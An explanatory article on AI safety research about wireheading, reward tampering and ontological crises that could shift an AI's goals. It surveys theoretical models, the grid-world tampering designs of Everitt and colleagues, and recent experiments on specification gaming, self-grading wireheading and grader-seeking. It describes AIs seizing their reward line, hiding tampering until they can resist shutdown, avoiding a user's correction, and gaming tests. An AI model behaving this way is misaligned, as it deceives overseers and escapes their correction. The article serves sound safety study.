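# Short-circuited reward, ontological revolution and change in an AI's goals

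## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Wireheading, or short-circuiting, is a failure in which an AI system that works for a reward takes control of the process that produces it, instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to measure. An ontological revolution is a change in the basic picture of the world that an agent or a science works with, as when physics gave up the classical atom. Researchers have mostly written about the two separately. Together they yield an argument about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. According to the argument, a new picture of the world can leave the terms of an agent's goal without anything definite to refer to, so the goal may shift. This applies even to an agent that has seized its own reward, which seems the most settled kind of agent because it wants only more of the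 same.

### A factory and its reward line

Suppose an AI system runs a factory that makes ball bearings. Every minute, a monitoring computer calculates a score between 0 and 1 from output, defects, energy use and accidents, and sends it to the AI over a data line. The AI's goal is to maximize its total score. For some years it does this by making good bearings cheaply. Then it gains write access to the line, sets the score to 1 and keeps it there. Later it discovers a deeper physics in which particles, wires and minutes are only rough summaries of something else. Its goal was to have a 1 on this line every minute for as long as possible, and it now has to work out what that goal means in the new physics.

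The AI in this story is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The score that arrives each minute is its reward signal. Its percept is everything it receives from outside in that minute, namely the score, the camera images and the sensor readings.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. For the factory AI, the utility of a future is the sum of the scores it would receive. If honest work scores 0.7 a minute, an honest year (525,600 minutes) has a utility of about 368,000, and a year with the line held at 1 has a utility of 525,600. Even if the attempt to hold the line at 1 carried a one-in-ten chance that the owners would switch the AI off at the start, its expected value would still be about 473,000.

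A second AI might run the same factory with a utility function that counts sound bearings. This AI gains nothing from write access to the line, since writing a 1 makes no bearings. An agent therefore has a reason to seize its reward signal only if its utility function is about the signal. Hibbard (2013) similarly argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that only agents built on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to get more reward, have a signal that they could seize in the original sense of wireheading. That sense comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain.

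The usual AI version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximise its future reward signal, discounted over time. He expects the AI to short-circuit the reward pathway and clamp the signal at its highest possible value. A signal held at that value is saturated. Every percept from then on contains the same maximum score, whatever happens to the bearings.

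The standard model of a pure reward maximiser is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating its percepts in response to its actions, and rules out those that disagree with what it has received so far. It gives each remaining program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted total of future reward. No physical computer could fully carry this out, since there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which will ever produce an output. AIXI is a limiting case that shows how a reward maximiser would behave with unlimited computing power. It also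 stands outside the world it reasons about. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, call it "fully dualistic" and contrast it with embedded agents, which have no sharp boundary with their environment and can reason about and alter their own parts. The factory AI is embedded. Its processors and reward line are made of the same matter as the bearings, so any new theory of matter applies to them too.

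### From caloric to molecular motion

An ontology here means the kinds of things, states and relations that an agent's model of the world contains. Ordinary learning doesn't change it. If the factory AI finds out that a grinding machine has worn down, it has a new belief about a familiar kind of object. An ontological revolution changes which kinds of objects the agent can have beliefs about. The history of heat shows how such a change affects statements that people have already made.

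In the late eighteenth century many chemists took heat to be a fluid. Antoine Lavoisier called it caloric and included it in his 1789 list of elements, alongside oxygen and hydrogen. Caloric was thought to have no detectable weight, to consist of particles that repelled one another, and to be impossible to create or destroy. The theory explained why bodies expand when warmed (the repelling particles push the matter apart) and why a hot body and a cold one settle at a temperature in between. In 1798 Count Rumford, who had been supervising the boring of cannon in Munich, reported that friction from a blunt borer kept producing heat for as long as the horses turned the machinery. A limited stock of fluid would have run out. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work it takes to warm a given weight of water by one degree. Within a generation most physicists had abandoned caloric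 and described heat in terms of the motion of molecules.

Much of what people knew about heat survived the end of caloric theory. Mixing equal weights of water at 20 and 60 degrees still gives water at about 40 degrees. Melting ice still takes in heat without getting warmer. Joseph Fourier's 1822 equation for the spread of heat through a solid bar still gives the right numbers, and engineers use it today. Other statements no longer describe anything real. Nobody now asks how strongly particles of caloric repel each other, because there are no such particles.

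Statements in between cause the most trouble for goals. "This tank holds more caloric than that one" can be translated in several ways. Caloric might become the energy of the molecules in the tank, their temperature, or their entropy, which measures how many ways the molecules could be arranged without any visible difference. (In Sadi Carnot's 1824 analysis of the steam engine, caloric passes undiminished from the hot side to the cold, as entropy does in an ideal engine.) These quantities don't always change together. When a gas spreads into an empty chamber, its energy stays the same and its temperature hardly changes, but its entropy rises. An agent ordered to keep as much caloric as possible in a tank would have had a clear task in 1790, but by 1870 it would have had several candidate tasks and no instructions for choosing among them.

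Peter de Blanc named this predicament an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent faces one when it upgrades or replaces its ontology and its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. In his example, an agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum ontology, which may contain no reference to atoms. This goal can survive the change, as it did for real thermostats, because physicists can define temperature by how a system's entropy changes with its energy, and that definition works equally well in quantum theory. Caloric illustrates the danger better, because more than one concept in the later theory could take its place.

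People can have such crises too. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, gives the example of someone who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on their old view have become obsolete or even meaningless.

### The seven steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent's goal is reward.
2. Once it is able to, the agent short-circuits its reward signal and holds it at the maximum.
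3. It goes on investigating the world.
4. Its investigations lead it to replace its basic ontology.
5. The terms of its goal have no settled meaning in the new ontology.
6. It must reinterpret those terms before it can go on pursuing the goal.
7. The content of its goal changes in the process, so designers cannot rely on a goal that they fixed in advance.

The steps need different kinds of evidence. Step 1 is true of AIXI by definition, but for a system trained with rewards it is an empirical claim that could be false. The training might produce a system that cares about bearings, its owners' approval, or some mixture that nobody intended.

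Step 2 has a mathematical side and an empirical one. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats the incentive to shortcut the reward sensor as the reason reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents. Even if an agent in a mathematical model has this incentive, a particular machine may not find the shortcut or take it. Researchers have begun to test whether machines do. For instance, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) combines formal conditions with trials on two language models.

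Whether the agent keeps investigating is a question for decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, once the agent's objective is precisely specified. Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in the usual formal models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. Step 3 therefore requires a saturated agent that still has decisions to make, such as how to protect the signal.

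Step 4 assumes that there is a deeper physics for the agent to find, and that the agent will adopt it by discarding its old categories. Both assumptions are empirical. The agent might instead keep its old categories as a convenient higher-level description, as bridge builders still use Newton's mechanics.

Part of step 5 is almost trivial mathematics. A utility function defined on states of the old ontology gives no output for a state of the new one until someone specifies how to translate between them. The philosophical part is much harder. The word "water" went on referring to the same stuff after chemists found that it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, whereas "caloric", the supposed fluid of heat, turned out to refer to nothing. The argument requires "reward" to turn out like "caloric", or at least to correspond to several different things in the new ontology, and an ontological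 revolution doesn't by itself guarantee either outcome.

The "must" in step 6 rests on de Blanc's point that an agent in crisis cannot plan towards its goal until it has resolved the crisis, because it cannot tell which outcomes are better. This holds for an agent that runs on its new model alone. A badly built system might carry on with its old preferences or stop making sense of the world altogether, and the LessWrong entry allows for both. Which happens depends on how engineers have built the system.

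Step 7 contains two claims. The first, that the goal's content changes and not just the code or wording that expresses it, is a philosophical claim about when two descriptions express the same goal. The second, that designers cannot rely on the original goal, is a practical claim, and it follows only if they could neither foresee nor steer the reinterpretation. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from alteration, because a future self that still has those goals will do more to achieve them. The factory AI would therefore guard its goal against tampering, but this would not prevent the change in step 7, because the AI itself no longer knows what keeping the goal would mean.

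### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the parts of this argument, but in different chapters. Chapter 8, on the ways a superintelligence project could end in catastrophe, describes a reward maximiser that clamps its own reward signal. Neither the chapter nor its endnotes connect this to a change of ontology. In the notes, Bostrom discusses the history of the word "wireheading", which he thinks the science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined, and grants that some reinforcement learners might harmlessly incapacitate themselves when they discover that they can clamp their own signal.

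Bostrom discusses the change of ontology some twenty-five pages later, in chapter 10, where the AI is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Its designers want it to use no more than certain "designated resources" and to keep its "impact" on the world small. Bostrom asks what happens to those instructions if the oracle goes through the equivalent of a scientific revolution. Scientists have dropped phlogiston (the substance that burning things supposedly gave off), élan vital (a force peculiar to living things) and absolute simultaneity, and a superintelligent AI might find that some present-day categories rest on equally basic mistakes. The oracle's goal system would need to be robust enough to carry the spirit of the original goal into the new ontology. In a note to this passage, Bostrom cites Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on scientific revolutions and de Blanc's paper, but doesn't mention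 agents that pursue reward.

The seven-step argument is thus best read as combining the wireheading literature, the source of its first two steps, with de Blanc's paper, which steps 4 to 6 apply. The claim that all these steps are true of a single agent is inferred from combining the two, and so is the conclusion about that agent's goal.

De Blanc's own paper counts against that inference. He treats agents like AIXI as an exception. If a utility function is defined entirely over percepts, the crisis does not arise, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world behind them. A 1 on the reward channel is still a 1 if the agent changes its physics. He rejects this solution, however, because a reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers want to see in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that supplies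 it. Designers therefore risk having the agent seize its reward signal if they define its goal over percepts, and risk an ontological crisis if they define it over the world. The seven steps require both problems in the same agent, which must seize its reward signal and then lose track of what that signal was.

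## Would a capable agent short-circuit its reward?

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, published the same year as de Blanc's paper, Ring and Orseau modelled agents that can manipulate their own percepts and asked which of them would do so.

### An agent that can rewrite its inputs

Ring and Orseau start from AIXI and add a "delusion box" to its world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box before reaching it. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the outside world and a program for the box to run on the next observation. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that alters any part of what it perceives, including the reward. For the factory AI, write access to the score line amounts to a delusion box that can alter only one number.

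Four agents get the box. They share a basic design and differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

The reinforcement learner's utility at each step is the reward in its percept, so it programs the box to output a constant 1. It does this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be its probability that there is a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth more than p per step, since the agent collects 1 if the box is real. Honest work is worth less than p·r̄ + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that in a world without a box it would always earn the maximum. The agent therefore switches to the box no later than when

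p > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 0.77 if honest work yields a reward of 0.7, as in the factory, and about 0.56 if it yields 0.2. An agent that already does well at its job has less to gain from a shortcut, so under this bound it may not take one until it is more confident that the shortcut will work.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. It judges success from its observations, so it too uses the box to produce the observations that count as success. If faking them takes 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the box is the better choice once p exceeds 2^−7, less than one per cent.

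The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input, so it has the box output something trivially predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that doesn't use the box. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, and it can't rule out anything about the world beyond the box from an input it wrote itself.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, but it still has an incentive to short-circuit because its utility function depends on its observations. The AI in the earlier example, which counts sound bearings, avoids this problem only if its utility function is defined over the bearings themselves. If it counts bearings in camera images, a good picture of a full crate placed in front of the lens yields as much utility as a full crate.

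Ring and Orseau describe these results as arguments, with proofs where possible. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to know about the box. Their first model also leaves out any danger to the agent. In their second model, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case of that model, a reward-seeking agent has the same best policy as an agent that aims only to survive.

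Yoshua Bengio and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2025, arguing that tampering is the rational policy for a true reward maximiser. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the agent really does maximise the reward it receives. If it does, and a safe shortcut is available, the conclusion follows almost from the meaning of "maximise". Whether anyone would end up building such an agent is harder to settle.

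### Two explanations of the same rewards

A system that learns from rewards has to work out where they come from. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that its training will leave a crucial point about this unsettled. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, explains why. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward.

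Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward might equal the number on the box, which the designers care about, or the number the camera sees. More training of the same kind cannot favour either explanation, because the two numbers have always agreed. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it rejects the explanation that mentions the box and from then on maximises the number the camera sees.

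In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model of reward. He goes through six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out treating the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
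4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, which in Cohen's view means taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, and the last two lead from there to permanent control.

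Some invented figures for the factory AI show how assumptions 2 to 4 work together. Suppose the AI gives up one minute's honest score, 0.7, to run a test, and control of the line would raise its score by 0.3 a minute. If it gives the proximal model a probability of 1 per cent, its expected gain from control over a year is about 1,577 points, far more than the 0.7 it gives up, so it should run the test. An agent that cares only about the next five minutes would expect to gain about 0.012 points and should leave the line alone. An agent that plans for a year but gives the proximal model a probability of one in a billion should also leave it alone.

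Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. For an agent that has only played chess, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a program that scores its games, so assumption 3 fails. Short-sighted agents break assumption 4. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks assumption 2, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

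The designers could try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by holding up a sheet of paper during training and pressing a button that marks the reward as invalid. The proximal model would still fit the training data with one more condition, that reward is the number the camera sees as long as nobody has pressed the button. Cohen allows that enough training of this kind might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to find out.

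Assumption 5 affects what we should expect to observe. Cohen thinks people would soon switch off an agent that tampered visibly before it could defend itself, and the agent would then lose everything. A reward maximiser that foresaw this would work honestly until it could defend itself. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore weak evidence against the argument, which makes the argument harder to test.

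The proximal model is a family of models. Besides the number shown to the camera, Cohen mentions the number that travels down a wire after software has read the image. His interviewers raise the value in a memory cell. The agent might overwrite that cell and then guard the computer, and Cohen agrees that this would be optimal under some models. So an agent that wants "reward" could mean several physical things by the word, even before any revolution in physics.

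### Does a trained agent want reward at all?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes step 1 in his post "Reward is not the optimization target". In the interview, one of the hosts explains the idea with dogs. Instead of training a dog with treats, someone could breed from the best performer in each litter. The dogs would get better at the task, but none of them would learn that anyone was selecting. Similarly, reward may shape an agent without becoming something the agent wants.

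The arithmetic of a common training method gives this some support. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, a network in situation s gives each action a probability π(a|s). When an action has earned reward R, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

R · ∇_θ log π(a|s).

The second factor is the direction of change that makes the action more probable, and R sets the size of the step. R is a multiplier in the update and need not be among the network's inputs. A network that has learned to run a factory this way may have acquired a strong tendency to make good bearings and no representation of the score at all. It has never earned anything by seizing the score line, so training has never strengthened that behaviour. (If it stumbled on the line while training continued, the same formula would strengthen whatever had led it there.)

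Cohen's first reply avoids the word "reward". He considers an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. It can succeed only if it treats something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing. If it can interfere with that observation, it is in the same position as the agent with the camera. His second reply is that a system is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to. Where someone else might say that a chess program simply wants to win, Cohen would say it believes that reward comes from winning. He thinks an agent would need an enormous built-in bias towards the distal model to reach that belief, and that designers shouldn't assume a general-purpose agent will have one.

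These replies are more convincing for agents that must discover new tasks as they go than for a system that does one kind of job and learned it thoroughly in training. Cohen concedes this with a chess example. It also matters whether the reward is visible to the agent. An agent guided by a score on its screen has a reason to tamper with that score, but it may be indifferent to a number in the training code that it has never seen. Experiments on trained systems can help show what such agents actually pursue.

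### Judging tampering by present values

Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and AI, points out that an agent with a definite goal judges tampering by its current values. An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to turn itself into one that is satisfied with rocks, because that would result in fewer diamonds.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that works this way and analyses it with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how an agent's decisions affect the world and its rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The method can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one is present, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

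An ordinary reinforcement learner's actions can affect the reward function that its computer will use later, and through it the agent's later rewards. The agent may therefore have a reason to change the function. The proposed remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score all future states with its current reward function. In symbols, the agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the setting of the reward function at that time. Changing a later Θ then no longer changes the total that the agent uses to judge its plans.

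In a small grid world that illustrates the effect, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past them. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings for rocks and diamonds itself. Everitt and colleagues work out the best policy for each of several agent designs.

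| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | The rewards it will actually receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Present reward function, allowing for later changes | Future states as its present function scores them | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Present reward function, ignoring later changes | The same, planning as if its function would never change | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
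| Direct learner | The intended reward function, inferred from what the user provides | Goes to a trustworthy user at once, then gathers diamonds |

Only the standard learner flips the settings. The agent that takes later changes into account causes a different problem by protecting a mistaken goal from correction. These results assume that the reward function scores states of the world without regard to its own setting, and that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails, for example, if other agents can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

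Tomasik's point protects against step 2 only for agents that value something outside the signal, such as diamonds or bearings. A defender of the seven-step argument can accept it in full, because it doesn't protect an agent for which step 1 is true. If an agent's current values are about the signal, an agent that judges by those values will favor tampering. Everitt and Hutter give such a utility function, which assigns to each state the reward that the agent would observe there after any interference with its sensors. It is highest where the sensors are stuck at the maximum.

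Even an agent that is meant to value diamonds can go wrong if its reward function relies on a camera to detect them. In another version of the grid world, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to part of the camera's lens. Its current reward function, applied to the camera's images, gives reward for the pictures. Ring and Orseau had already noted that Schmidhuber's self-modifying design, the Gödel machine, would not stop an agent from using the delusion box.

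Everitt and colleagues address this problem with a proposal by Hibbard, in which the reward function is based on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens knows that no diamond is there. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Basing reward on beliefs to prevent faked inputs therefore exposes the goal to changes in the agent's model, and an ontological revolution is a much larger change of that sort.

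### Reward as evidence

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposed in 2026 that reward signals are evidence about value. On this view, a signal that the agent has manufactured is misleading evidence, like a normal reading from a thermometer that a feverish patient has cooled. An agent that understood this would have no use for the signal.

Ten years earlier, Everitt and Hutter had designed an agent on a similar principle. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. They found that, on its own, this design still leads the agent to choose exactly as a plain reward maximiser would. The agent starts with a list of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. When it receives reward r in state s, it discards every candidate that gives s a value other than r. It then values s at the average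 of the remaining candidates, which is r because they all give s that value. The expected value of every action is therefore the same as its expected reward.

In their chess example, an agent can steer towards a loss or a neutral position. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct view that a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the view that a loss is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 on both views. The agent can also fix its sensor at 1. If it then loses on purpose, the only view that fits the reading is that losing is good. The agent has manufactured evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy, so it values the loss at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

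Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint. For every state the agent makes two predictions. One, B(r|s), is the probability that its sensor will show reward r. The other, C(r|s), is the probability that r is the state's true value, according to the candidate utility functions. The agent may take an action only if

B(r|s) = C(r|s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, B gives a reading of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the action. With an honest sensor a loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent chooses the neutral position. Nobody has to give it a list of forbidden kinds of tampering.

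They also tried the idea in a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The plain reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. In most versions of the simulation, the constraint limited the other agent to states with an accurate sensor. The proof and the simulation cover only a single action followed by a single reward, and both require the two sets of predictions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. How to guarantee this agreement in a realistic system remains an open problem.

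De Font-Reaulx could answer that the unconstrained agent reasons badly. It fixes its sensor at 1 and treats the reading as though the chess judge had issued it. An agent with a correct model of how its sensor's readings can differ from the judge's rewards would learn nothing from a reading it produced itself. Everitt and Hutter accept that such an agent would probably avoid wireheading, but they fear that in most settings the model would be too hard to specify. The direct learner in the grid world has the same difficulty. It never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from data how the user's signals relate to that reward, and the designers have to specify the relationship themselves.

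This is also the point on which de Font-Reaulx and Cohen disagree about the sheet of paper. If reward is evidence about value, the number on the paper shows only that something is blocking the view of the box, but if reward is whatever number arrives, it shows that the box never mattered. The agent's experience is identical in both cases, so the difference has to come from its design or from what its training happened to instil.

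### Which agents reach step 2

Step 2 holds for an agent whose utility function is about its percepts, provided the agent can find a shortcut, can expect to keep control of it, and cares about a long enough future for the gain to outweigh the risk. AIXI has such a utility function. Among trained systems, this kind of utility function is more plausible in a general agent that must work out new tasks from feedback than in an agent that plays only one game.

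Four kinds of agent generally stop before step 2: knowledge seekers, very short-sighted agents, agents that treat reward as evidence under Everitt and Hutter's constraint, and agents that value states of the world and can recognise those states reliably. The last two stop because their goals concern the world beyond the signal, which also leaves them exposed to ontological crises.

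## What do experiments on existing AI systems show about reward-seeking?

The factory AI could cheat in two ways. If the monitoring computer checks only the top layer of each crate, the AI could exploit this flaw in the test by putting good bearings on top and scrap underneath. Or it could alter the measurement itself by writing its own number on the score line. Neither trick shows what the AI's goal is, because the AI may only be repeating behavior that was rewarded before. Step 1 of the argument is about the agent's goal, so evidence for it has to show that a system represents its reward and acts on that representation.

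Existing systems often exploit flawed tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a language model can score highly by doing something unintended. In most of the settings, every model they tested did this at a rate too high to ignore. xAI's Grok 4 did it most and Anthropic's Claude models least. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models also find more sophisticated exploits. These results are evidence about how well designers write tests, and only indirectly about step 1.

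### Systems that can write their own score

Aslanides's *AIXIJS* (2016) includes an early demonstration of tampering that runs in a web browser. An agent that approximates AIXI walks around a grid looking for a dispenser of reward. A special square lets it rewrite its sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about 10^16. The agent plans six moves ahead, so it searches normally until it can reach the square within six moves, then heads straight for it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action gives the same reward. Step 1 is true of this agent by construction, as it is of AIXI, so the demonstration doesn't show whether training produces such planners.

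Later researchers turned to language models. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues found that models trained in environments with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward. Metoyer (2026) lists this paper among the forerunners in *Satisfied, Not Solving*.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examines what happens when a model is rewarded according to the grade it gives its own answer. It used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: telling whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the Control condition, an external check of the answer set the reward. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but this grade did not affect the reward.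 In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade for its own answer was used as the reward.

On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. The average self-grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. When the grade did not determine the reward, the gap was still about 0.55 on summaries, but it was close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. More than half of the inflation on summaries therefore seems to be overconfidence that occurs even without an incentive. Mistral inflated its grades while keeping an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75, which shows that a model can corrupt its score while still doing the task.

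The paper also proves that inflating the grade increases reward, for much the same reason that using a delusion box does. But the models did not have to work this out. The grade was part of their output, so policy-gradient training could lead a model to write a 1 after every answer without any idea of what the number does. The experiment shows trained systems corrupting a measurement, but it is little evidence of whether they want reward.

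### A satisfaction signal that the agent can fill

Metoyer's own experiments are the closest laboratory case to a saturated reward. An agent in a small grid has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time until the agent relieves it. The total pressure D is the sum of the squares of the three numbers, which makes it 0.75 at the start. At each step the agent receives the fall in pressure as a reward:

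r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}.

When these rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate pressures cancel, leaving the pressure at the start minus the pressure at the end. The needs can therefore contribute at most 0.75. Solving the task can add as much as 1 more. Some of the agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero.

The parallel with the factory AI's score line is imperfect, because a line held at 1 keeps giving reward, whereas an agent with no needs left gets no more reward until its needs grow back. In both cases, though, the agent can directly raise a capped signal to its maximum without doing the work the signal was meant to encourage.

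In the first task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the second, KeyCorridor, it must use a key to get to a ball. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents learned the task without the button, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In KeyCorridor, the button cut the number from 20 of 20 to none.

The agents would have earned more by both pressing the button and solving the task, which suggests that they didn't give up the task for easy satisfaction. On the DoorKey layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent that pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task could earn at least 1.46, with later rewards discounted. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They behaved almost at random, pressing the button less often than chance when their needs grew slowly and more often than chance when their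 needs grew fast. Metoyer concludes that the algorithm failed to learn the task. One possible reason is that a nearly random agent with a button already collects most of the available relief, and this frequent reward obscures the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer has not tested this explanation.

The signal was helpful as long as the agents could not fill it themselves. In one DoorKey setting, 11 of 20 agents succeeded with the task reward alone, 20 of 20 with the satisfaction signal added, and 1 of 20 with both the signal and the button. Charging the agents for each press restored the task:

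| Price per press | Agents that solved DoorKey | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

On a simplified grid, a perfect planner stops pressing once the penalty for pressing passes about 0.011, which lies between the two penalties where the trained agents' behaviour changed. Metoyer had predicted that at a penalty of 0.1 most agents would keep pressing and only 3 of 20 would solve the task.

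Nine of the 23 pre-registered hypotheses failed, including that one. Some DoorKey agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. Metoyer expected the same in KeyCorridor, with up to 12 of 20 agents doing it at the fastest growth rate, but no agent there kept it up. Metoyer also expected that, of the agents that reached the goal and later failed, at least a fifth would have partly learned the task before losing it. Only 7 of 77 had, and most had never learned the task they seemed to have abandoned.

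Step 2 of the argument describes an agent that seizes its reward because it wants reward. Metoyer's agents show that a system can get a full reward signal and leave its task undone in a much less purposeful way. The evidence comes from two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a system's goal from its full reward signal.

### Does behaviour follow beliefs about the grader?

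A grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, such as a program that tests the model's code. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims at what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

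They generate thousands of fake memos, articles and papers according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and train a copy of the model on them. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never describe an AI acting on these preferences, so the model has nothing to imitate. Let G_f mean that the grader G prefers style f, and D_¬f that the other party D prefers its opposite. If R is the rate at which a copy's code shows style f, the measure is

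R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over a competing one. Just stating the preferences in the prompt works badly because models suspect they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the team attributes to how that version was trained. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b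 and 86 in the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and only 15 in the cheating one.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over other parties grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but weaker or mixed on some of the other evaluations.

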